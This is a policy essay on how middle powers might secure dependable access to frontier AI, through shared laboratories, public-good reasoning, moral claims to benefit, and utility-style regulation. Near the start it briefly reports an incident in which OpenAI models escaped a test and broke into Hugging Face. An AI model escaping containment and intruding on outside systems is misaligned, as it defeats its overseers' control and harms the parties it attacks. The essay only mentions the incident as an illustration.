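Most of this year's proposals come from middle powers or are written for them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses that term for jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have enough market size, regional influence or regulatory activity to affect how developers deploy their models.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026), in *Access is Not Safety*, want a few countries to start a partnership and admit others later. Sweden could contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, and other members could contribute chips or specialised data. They argue that buying access, even dependable access, would give Sweden no say in how developers train and test their models. They illustrate the danger with an incident in July, when OpenAI lost control of models that escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face.

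They also describe the main weakness of their plan. Europe has about a tenth as much working AI compute as the United States, and they expect a large gap to remain until at least 2030. New techniques let data centres in different countries work on one training run, but nobody has yet demonstrated the most promising of these at the scale of the largest models. In an experiment from 2022 that Belfield cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train in this way. The techniques have improved a lot since then, but they can only combine the chips Europe already has.

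The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* starts with researchers and technical organisations instead of governments. About 30 people met in Paris in May 2026 and sketched how a consortium could build a frontier model, with each partner keeping control of its own data and computers. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a single global project, mainly as a way to end the race between companies. It warns that the project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination and could become powerful relative to any one member state. A small member might then have no more influence over the project than it has over OpenAI today.

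No government appears to have adopted any of these plans, though Public AI (2025), a group that wants a multilateral laboratory modelled on the aircraft maker Airbus, says its proposal is informing discussions with policymakers. In a small practical step, the French computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol are working on ways to train models across French and British machines without moving sensitive data, according to Popa-Fabre and colleagues.

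Governments have been more enthusiastic about new forums, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists shared evaluation methods, compatible standards and capacity building among the things such multilateral bodies provide, but it does not list models.

The most practical scheme, and one of the smallest, is Taylor and Tan's proposal in *Public AI is the new multilateralism* that middle powers expand the Public AI Inference Utility. This non-profit lets people anywhere use the Swiss model Apertus and other open models through a website. It only has to run the models, which costs far less than training them. A government that joined could get something useful for its money within a year, but the models would not be as capable as Claude or Kimi unless the service hosted the largest open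 ones.

### A rule-breaker, a cut-off and a free rival

If a member government used a shared model to break into a neighbour's electricity grid, a central service could suspend that government's access the same day. If the government already had the model's weights, the other members could withhold only new versions and new chips. The F-35 programme shows how much easier it is to exclude a partner before delivery. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the programme for buying a Russian air defence system, although Turkey had made parts for the aircraft and paid about $1.4 billion. Turkey's first jets were still in the United States and stayed there.

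Someone also has to decide whether a member has broken the rules. In the American-led partnership, the US government would decide, and it could act quickly but would be unlikely to punish itself. In a partnership of equals, the other members might prefer to overlook a violation by a country that supplied, for example, a fifth of the chips. Withdrawing a country's certificate would be a harsher penalty, since it would hurt hospitals and companies that had done nothing wrong. The exception for India in 2008 suggests that countries with large markets would rarely face this penalty.

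The host government might instead order the service to stop, as the United States did in June. A Collaborative that bought hosted access to Claude would lose it along with everyone else. The American-led partnership's central service would stop too, but its local operators could continue if nobody abroad controlled their chips. Certification would be little help, because if the organisation withdrew the United States' certificate, its members would have to refuse the American AI they had wanted to keep.

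A bridge-power partnership should be less likely to withhold a model from everybody. Popa-Fabre and colleagues argue that states with different interests would find it hard to agree to do this, whereas one state can decide alone. This is probably the best argument for shared ownership, but it holds only if no member can stop the service by itself. CERN's agreements with its host states bar local officials from entering its premises without permission. A shared AI service would need at least that much protection. It would also need American chips for its next cluster, and copies of the model in two or more countries, which would increase the risk of theft.

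The last case is an open-weight model that matches the shared one. Few countries would accept inspections or American direction in return for a model they could download, although they might still accept them for chips. A bridge-power partnership that had just spent $27 billion on a cluster and a training run would struggle to justify doing so again. Popa-Fabre and colleagues reply that the researchers, data and computers would still be valuable. They also expected national security agencies to press developers not to publish the most capable models. Moonshot published Kimi K3 eight months after their proposal, though China's draft export controls may yet prove that prediction right.

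The modest version of the Collaborative would cope best with a free rival model. It could download and distribute that model and spend the savings on servers, training and local language data, which its members would need anyway.

### Why Intelsat became a private company

Belfield mentions Intelsat as a precedent, as do Popa-Fabre and colleagues. It is one of the few shared technology bodies that sold an everyday service to most of the world. Eleven countries founded it in 1964 to own and run communications satellites, which few of them could afford alone. Its first satellite, launched in April 1965, could carry 240 telephone calls or one television channel across the Atlantic. By the Moon landing in 1969, its network covered most of the world.

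Each country chose a telephone authority or company to invest in Intelsat. The American company Comsat began with 61 per cent of the shares and managed the system. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 based each member's share on its use of the satellites and capped any member's vote at 40 per cent. The American share fell to about a quarter by the 1980s as other countries made more calls. An AI partnership could also base shares on use, so that a founder would not keep control merely because it had paid first.

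Intelsat charged the same price for the same service everywhere, so busy routes such as London to New York helped pay for quiet ones. Poorer countries got international connections that a private company might not have built. But this depended on Intelsat having few competitors, and the United States helped protect it. When France and Germany needed an American rocket to launch their communications satellites in the 1970s, the United States agreed only on the condition that the satellites did not compete commercially with Intelsat. The two countries accepted, and Europe then built its own rocket, Ariane. Governments that depend on American chips may well decide to build their own too, though a competitive chip industry would take much longer to develop than Ariane did.

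American policy changed in 1984, when President Reagan allowed private companies to launch competing international satellites. The first was launched in 1988, the year the first fibre-optic cable crossed the Atlantic. The newcomers competed for the busy routes and had no duty to serve the quiet ones. Intelsat struggled to respond because it needed agreement among more than a hundred governments, many of whose telephone companies were both its owners and customers. Its competitors complained that its treaty status gave it unfair legal privileges. In 2000 the US Congress passed a law that would restrict Intelsat's business in the United States unless it became private. In July 2001 the members transferred the satellites to a new company in exchange for shares.

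Intelsat had more than twenty years to establish itself before serious competition arrived, but a shared AI laboratory would have competitors from its first day, some of them giving their models away. Customers could also use the laboratory's model outputs to train a competing model, a practice known as distillation. Intelsat faced no similar risk of customers copying its satellites. When Intelsat became private, governments kept a small treaty organisation to ensure the company kept serving the poorest countries. An AI body meant to help Malawi would need a similar obligation from the start, because the customers who pay for most of the service will also have the most alternatives.

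## Whether access should be treated as a public good

In 1961, the UN General Assembly declared that satellite communication should be available to all nations without discrimination. People who want the same for frontier AI often call it a public good, but they can mean three different things.

In economics, calling access to AI a public good means that one person's use leaves no less for others and that suppliers can't easily stop anyone from using it. As a policy claim, it means that governments should make AI available to everyone, as they do with street lighting. As a moral claim, it means that everyone is entitled to benefit from AI, regardless of who built it.

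These claims are independent of one another. A school meal is not a public good in the economic sense, because two children can't eat the same meal and a school could refuse to serve a child who hasn't paid, yet many governments provide free meals. The formula for a nerve agent would become a public good in that sense if somebody published it, but no government should publish it. And someone can believe that farmers in Malawi deserve a share of the wealth AI creates without believing that the farmers need Claude accounts.

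### Which forms of access are public goods

The economic definition of a public good goes back to a 1954 article by Paul Samuelson. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if the supplier can keep people out at a reasonable cost. Both properties vary in degree. Stinckwich and colleagues set out the four combinations. Private goods such as food are both rival and excludable, while club goods such as streaming services are excludable but not rival. Common-pool resources such as fish stocks are rival, but it is hard to keep people away from them. Public goods such as street lighting are neither rival nor excludable.

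| Good | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the supplier keep people out? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes | Yes | Private good |
| Hosted access | Slightly, or a lot when the provider's chips are busy | Yes, by closing an account | Club good, closer to a private good at busy times |
| Published weights | No | Hardly, once people have copies | Public good |
| Early access for defenders | Slightly, since each new member adds to the risk of a leak | Yes | Club good |
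| Published safety research | No | Hardly | Public good |

Hosted access is rival when a provider's chips are all busy, though it can look non-rival because millions of people use the same model at once. Every request occupies chips for a short time, so a provider with none free has to slow its users down, limit their use or buy more chips.

Published weights are the only form of access to a model that comes close to a textbook public good. But the developer decides whether to publish them, and the computers that run them are still private goods.

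Partners in a scheme such as Glasswing can all use the same model to search for flaws without interfering with one another. Their head start lasts only while attackers are excluded, so it cannot be made a public good. The repairs they make to shared software such as Linux, however, are a public good because every user can install them.

Published safety research is also a public good. If a researcher publishes a reliable test of whether a model is hiding its abilities, a regulator in Nairobi can use it as freely as OpenAI can.

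This classification helps show what governments should pay for. Markets usually supply too little of a public good because people can benefit without paying. A developer that spends $10 million on a safety test also helps its competitors, so developers will probably spend less on such tests than they are worth to the world. That is a good reason for governments to fund safety research and repairs to shared software. The case for funding hosted access is weaker, since companies can charge for it and already sell it in most countries. With a club good, the more common problem is that the price keeps out people whom the supplier could serve for very little, and a discount for them is a simpler remedy than public ownership.

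Published weights are harder to classify. Economic theory predicts that companies will supply too few of them, but Chinese companies currently supply many for their own commercial reasons and are not obliged to continue.

### The GPS signal

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a public good that one state supplies to the whole world. The US military runs the satellites, which broadcast to anyone with a receiver. A fishing boat off Montevideo that uses the signal leaves just as much for everyone else, and the United States doesn't know the boat is there. President Reagan promised free civilian use in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course.

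The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until May 2000, so a position could be wrong by about 100 metres. Typical errors fell to 20 metres or less once it stopped. In 2007 the government decided to buy future satellites that can't degrade the signal in this way, but it can still jam the civilian signal in a particular region. The satellites also broadcast an encrypted signal for the American military and approved allies. The civilian signal is a public good and the encrypted signal is a club good, and the US government decides which users get which.

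Calling AI a public good would not make access to it dependable. A free hosted model would be like GPS, because the supplier would keep the equipment and could degrade or stop the service. If the weights were published, the supplier couldn't alter the copies people had already downloaded.

GPS also has a legal commitment that hosted AI lacks. American law requires the Defense Department to provide the civilian signal continuously, worldwide and without direct charges. A foreign user would probably struggle to enforce that law, but Congress would have to change it before the department could start charging. A similar law for AI would cost much more to honour, because each additional user of a hosted model needs chips and electricity, while an additional GPS receiver costs the United States nothing.

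### Five arguments for a moral claim to benefit

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) defend the moral claim in detail in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, beginning with two inventions. In the 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births, and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 a Volvo engineer invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent for free.

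Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies. By "advanced" they mean technologies that can transform many parts of life and create enormous value if people distribute and use them well. They expect AI to qualify but don't assume it.

A material benefit has to be something a person can actually enjoy. A claim to such benefits is weaker than a right of access because it could be satisfied without access, for example by an AI-designed malaria drug in a village where nobody has ever used a model. It is also stronger, because nominal access is not enough to satisfy it if people can't use it, as with a free ChatGPT account in a village without electricity.

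#### Human rights

Everyone has a right to basics such as food, health and education. If a technology is necessary to secure these rights, or the best feasible way to secure them, people who lack the basics have a claim to it, and those who control the technology may have a duty to help when governments fail. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights also gives everyone a right to share "in scientific advancement and its benefits", though the same article protects the interests of authors.

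The main difficulty is that hardly anyone needs AI to secure a basic right today. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept this for many standard uses, but expect that to change if AI becomes as important as electricity. They also accept that the claim to access ends once people's basic needs are met.

This argument can support access to a model when nothing else would do the job, as with a diagnostic tool in a district without doctors. More often it supports access to a service that relies on a model, rather than to the model itself. For example, a family on a flood plain has a strong claim to flood warnings, but the weather office can run the model that predicts the floods.

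#### Beneficence

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on the principle that people who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it. They don't rely on the more demanding view that everyone must do whatever produces the most good, because many philosophers reject it. That view would oblige developers to spread AI's benefits as widely as they could.

Critics can object that giving everyone free access to a frontier model would be very expensive. At the early-2025 price of about $18 a month for moderate use, a billion people would use $216 billion worth of AI a year. Prices have since fallen, and a developer's costs are lower than its prices, but the total cost would still be very high. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost should be weighed against the benefit. That answer is more convincing for a government than for a company that could go bankrupt.

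Beneficence covers every kind of benefit, even after basic needs are met, but it gives priority to whatever helps most. In a low-income country, that may well be a power line rather than access to AI. Harms count too, so beneficence would be a reason against publishing a model that helped criminals more than everyone else.

#### The luck of birth

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country. Nobody chooses where to be born, and many people think it is unfair for anyone to be worse off through no fault of their own. If technology strongly affects how countries develop, and fortunate people have a duty to reduce that unfairness, they should use technology to do so.

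Some philosophers accept that the situation is unfair but deny that it creates duties for people who did nothing to cause it. A harder question for AI is why the remedy should be technology rather than money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that technology shapes opportunities for a long time, and that rich countries are not transferring enough money anyway. This gives a developer good reason to help with the means it has, but it doesn't give a child in Malawi a claim to AI in particular, because a vaccination programme might improve that child's prospects much more.

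#### The shared stock of knowledge

AI developers build on centuries of mathematics and science, much of it publicly funded. They also depend on people working today, including teachers, miners and those who wrote their training data. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that anyone who takes so much from a common effort should give something back, and that everyone who contributes should get something in return.

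The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people who merely receive a public good don't owe anything for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI developers do more than receive, since they collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell products made from it. This seems right, and it makes the argument that they owe something in return stronger for AI developers than for most inventors.

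It is harder to show that everyone has contributed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that the argument may not be fully universal unless all people also own the Earth's natural resources in common. They add that nobody could measure each person's contribution, so the practical solution is to benefit everyone. But even a rough estimate suggests that claims based on contribution alone would be weakest for the people who need help most. A farmer in Malawi, for example, has probably contributed much less to Claude than an American journalist has, because few people have written text in Chichewa that developers could use.

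This argument supports publishing research, sharing profits, and perhaps offering discounts to people whose work went into the training data. It gives less support to publishing model weights, because Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept limits on sharing knowledge that people could use to cause serious harm. In those cases they would deliver the benefit through safer tools and services.

#### Global economic justice

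Many philosophers think that a state must justify the rules it enforces to the people who live under them, including the rules that determine who becomes rich. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh apply the same reasoning to the world economy. Countries cooperate through trade, powerful states and institutions enforce the rules, and people can't opt out of the effects. Current trade rules often protect industries in rich countries at the expense of poorer ones, so those who gain from the system should help correct it.

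Opponents reply that this kind of justice applies only among citizens who share a government, or that the proper remedy for bad trade rules is to improve them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out that the world falls short of even fairly weak standards of global justice, and they argue that developers shouldn't wait for governments to act.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's reasoning seems to apply directly to export controls, though they don't discuss them here. The American chip rule of November 2026 binds companies in Malaysia, which had no vote on it. Even someone who rejects global redistribution could think the United States owes Malaysians an explanation and a fair way to obtain a licence.

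#### How far the arguments reach

Together, the arguments make a good case that everyone should gain something significant from AI, but they leave open how. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call their position largely "mechanism agnostic" and would accept direct access, ordinary markets, public services or a share of the profits. They would also allow inventors to earn a fair return and people who contributed more to receive more. They reject only the idea of a moral right to keep all the benefits.

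The arguments therefore offer little help to a British bank that lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days in June. The bank's customers already benefit from AI in many ways, and none of the five arguments establishes a right to uninterrupted access to a particular model. A claim to dependable access would need a different basis. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention several other arguments without developing them. One that might provide this basis is that wide access could limit some parties' ability to impose their will on others. Another of the undeveloped arguments is that people exposed to a technology's risks may deserve compensation. A hospital in Montevideo that faces attackers who use AI could cite that argument when asking for help with its defences.

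### AI systems as digital public goods

The UN-backed register of digital public goods puts into practice a version of the policy claim that access should be treated as a public good. In late 2019, Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and an Indian think tank set up the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which keeps the register. To qualify, software or data must meet nine requirements, including an approved open licence, good documentation, respect for privacy, a design that avoids harm, and relevance to the UN's development goals. The register had 241 entries in early 2026, but no AI system has yet qualified.

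A digital public good has to meet requirements beyond those for a public good in the economic sense. Anyone can copy Kimi K3, but Moonshot's own licence would probably disqualify it as a digital public good. GLM-5.2 has an approved licence, but to qualify, Z.ai would also have to provide enough information about the training data and show that it had designed the model to avoid harm.

In July 2026 Stinckwich and colleagues published an assessment of how AI fits these requirements. They reviewed existing policies and research, interviewed 20 experts, and surveyed 37 people from governments, companies, universities, civil society and the UN. Nine of the 20 interviewees wanted a separate definition for AI, four opposed one, and seven preferred to adapt the existing definition.

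The 37 experts surveyed rated free access without interference by third parties as the most important quality, at 4.70 out of 5 on average. Being free of charge came last, at 4.03, though respondents from countries less prepared for AI rated it higher. Respondents who rated open-source release highly tended to rate public benefit lower. The sample is small, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that experts don't treat openness and public benefit as the same thing.

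Stinckwich and colleagues conclude that openness is a matter of degree, since a developer can publish a model's weights and keep the training data private. If a health ministry trained a model on patient records to help nurses recognise sepsis, publishing the records would violate patients' privacy, but a strict rule on open data would keep a useful model off the register. The researchers would consider controlled access to such data, with clear documentation.

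They also conclude that an open licence doesn't guarantee any public benefit, because many people lack the computers and skills to use an open model. One check at release is not enough, since users can later retrain a model or apply it to something its developer never tested. They therefore want continued testing, a way to report incidents, and remedies for people the system harms. These recommendations are sensible, but a small team in Dodoma would find it harder to pay for the work than Google would.

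### How China and the United Nations use the phrase

China's government uses "public good" more often than most, but its wording varies. The official English version of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". Sinocism, a newsletter on China, translates the same sentence to say that AI "can also serve as" one, which describes a possibility rather than a fact. The plan contains 13 calls for action but no sums of money or deadlines.

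President Xi later used the phrase to promote the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in late 2025, he said it could make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The newspaper also noted that the United States had rejected efforts to regulate AI through international bodies.

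In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi (2026) said that China was committed to "providing international public goods relating to AI". He then listed China's diplomatic work, including a UN resolution, an action plan and WAICO. His new promises were 5,000 places on training courses and seminars over five years, AI application centres with six regional organisations, and help for 30 countries to use a Chinese weather-warning system, but he did not promise access to a model.

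The weather warnings probably fit the phrase "public good" best. Everyone who hears a storm warning on the radio can use it without leaving less for others. It is also the kind of benefit Gabriel and Kasirzadeh have in mind, because people gain from AI without having to operate it.

Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) reports that China's National Development and Reform Commission released another plan on the same day, to advance Xi's view that AI "should be an international public good". The plan's full Chinese text comes closer to offering access, proposing affordable computing services for developing countries and the sharing of general-purpose models, but it again gives no amounts or dates. Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry, told Global Times in *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026) that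 affordable computing services were a key focus of the plan.

The chair's statement from the Shanghai conference, in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), describes open source as a vital path to inclusive AI. It adds that companies' independent choices deserve respect and that sharing should rest on sound protection of intellectual property. A Chinese company could therefore keep its best model closed without departing from the statement. The RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, reports in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) that WAICO's objectives include increasing access to AI technologies and services.

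In October 2026, three months after Xi's speech, China proposed export licences for its leading models. Xi had criticised "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, so other governments may reasonably ask how the proposal fits with that criticism. China can answer that it promises automatic licences for open releases, but it would still decide who qualifies. Xi did not use the term "public good" in his remarks to Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November 2026, and the $20 million he pledged was for the group's practical cooperation in general.

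UN bodies also use the phrase mainly to describe a goal. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments committed to developing and sharing "open artificial intelligence models and open standards that benefit society as a whole" by 2030. The compact is not binding, and it doesn't make any government responsible for building a model. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, wrote in a foreword to the assessment by Stinckwich and colleagues that he hoped it would help AI become "a global public good". In another foreword, Tshilidzi Marwala, who heads the United Nations University, explains that "open" describes a system's licence, while "public good" describes who benefits. The distinction is useful, but economists define the term differently, and a good can meet their definition even if it brings little benefit to anyone.

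### The case for limiting access

Economic theory can also support restricting access. If criminals can download a model that can break into hospital networks, every hospital is at greater risk. Safety from such attacks is itself a public good, and restricting the model helps provide it. A hospital in Montevideo is safer while criminals can't use Mythos 5, whether or not the hospital has access.

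Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would accept such a restriction as long as people could still benefit in other ways. For example, a developer could withhold the model but use it to repair software that everyone relies on. The argument for exclusion applies only to dangerous capabilities, and only while attackers can't get them elsewhere, so it doesn't justify withholding a model that translates medical leaflets.

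The argument about revenue is less dramatic but may apply to more models. Training a frontier model is expensive, and investors won't fund the next one if everybody can have the current one for free. Volvo is a poor comparison because it made its money from cars and could afford to give away its seat belt design, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI mainly sell their models.

Developers don't need the same revenue from every customer. They can charge less in poorer countries, or publish a model once a better one has replaced it. Patents involve a similar compromise, since inventors get a monopoly for a limited time, usually 20 years, in return for publishing how the invention works. An AI model loses most of its commercial value much sooner, so delayed publication could cost a developer fairly little, provided the old model was safe to release and didn't compete too closely with the new one.

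Governments also have special duties to their own citizens. Few people would expect the United States to supply a cyber weapon to a government that was likely to use it against American hospitals. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh focus on the duties of those who control a technology's development, so their arguments do not establish when a government may stop a company from sharing it. A developer that accepted all five arguments could still face criminal penalties for acting on them.

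But a duty to protect citizens doesn't justify every restriction that a government calls a security measure. The case for a restriction is strong when officials can identify a dangerous capability and a likely attacker, and when no narrower measure would work. It is much weaker when they cut off allies and rivals alike without giving reasons, as Commerce Secretary Lutnick did in June. A government that restricts a model could also help the people it shuts out, for example by sharing the repairs the model makes possible.

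### Utilities, basic service and public models

Several arrangements lie between an open market and free access for everyone. One is to regulate frontier developers as utilities. In many countries, an electricity company has to serve anyone in its area who pays, charge published prices and give notice before disconnecting a customer. It can refuse to connect a house with dangerous wiring, but it should tell the owner what to repair.

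Similar rules for AI would require a developer to publish its criteria, explain a refusal and offer an independent appeal. They would help a security team that lost its approved access through a technical fault, and they would need little public money. But a regulator has little power outside its own country, which is a problem for dependent states. If Uruguay imposed a duty to serve, OpenAI could leave such a small market. If the United States imposed one, it would probably protect American customers first, and an export order would override it for everyone else. The European Union has more leverage because developers want to sell there, but it can't overrule an American export order either.

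Access could also be provided as a universal basic service. Everyone would have free or cheap access to a capable model, but only vetted users could use models above a certain danger threshold. This fits the moral arguments fairly well, since most of the uses that matter for health and education don't need the most dangerous capabilities.

The threshold would be difficult to set because developers can't always remove a model's ability to attack code without weakening its ability to repair it. Safeguards don't fully solve this problem, as the June ban on Fable 5 showed. A basic service would be more dependable if it used a model that was acceptably safe even without safeguards. Its users would have a weaker model than paying customers, but officials would have less reason to interrupt the service.

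The cost of funding access would depend on how much people used it. For illustration, if a small model cost 50 cents per user per month, serving 700 million people in the poorest countries would cost $4.2 billion a year, more than the $3 billion the UN Secretary-General has requested for a Global Fund on AI. Most of those people are not yet online, so a sensible fund would start with far fewer users and spend more on internet connections.

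Governments could instead provide public models. Sitaraman and Parek distinguish four ways governments organise public AI: outsourced provision, networked collaboration, a fusion of state and company, and public options. A public option is generally a service the government offers alongside private ones. The choice among these affects how much a government still depends on companies. For example, a ministry that pays a company to supply a "public" model could lose access to it as easily as any other customer.

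Public ownership doesn't by itself create a public good. Time on Europe's public supercomputers is a private good in the economic sense, because two research teams can't use the same chip-hour. The Swiss model Apertus is a public good because its developers published the weights, so people in Malawi can use it without taking anything from the Swiss. But because countries can use a published model without having funded it, each government may prefer to let another pay. Countries could reduce this free-riding by sharing the cost, as CERN's members do.

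| Position | What users would get | Who would pay | Protection from a foreign cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated utility | Published terms, notice and an appeal | Customers | Little, because an export order would override the duty to serve |
| Universal basic service | A capable model below the danger threshold | Governments, donors or a levy on developers | Little if a foreign company hosts it, good if it uses downloaded weights |
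| Public model with published weights | A copy to run and adapt | The governments that train it | Good for existing copies, none for future versions |

A country could combine these positions. The Montevideo hospital could run a public model on local servers to summarise records and draft discharge letters, and the model would keep working whatever the US or Chinese government decided. To search its own software for serious flaws, the hospital would probably still have to apply to Anthropic or OpenAI for access to a more dangerous model. Under rules like those for utilities, the company could still refuse, but it would have to give a reason, and the hospital could challenge the decision.
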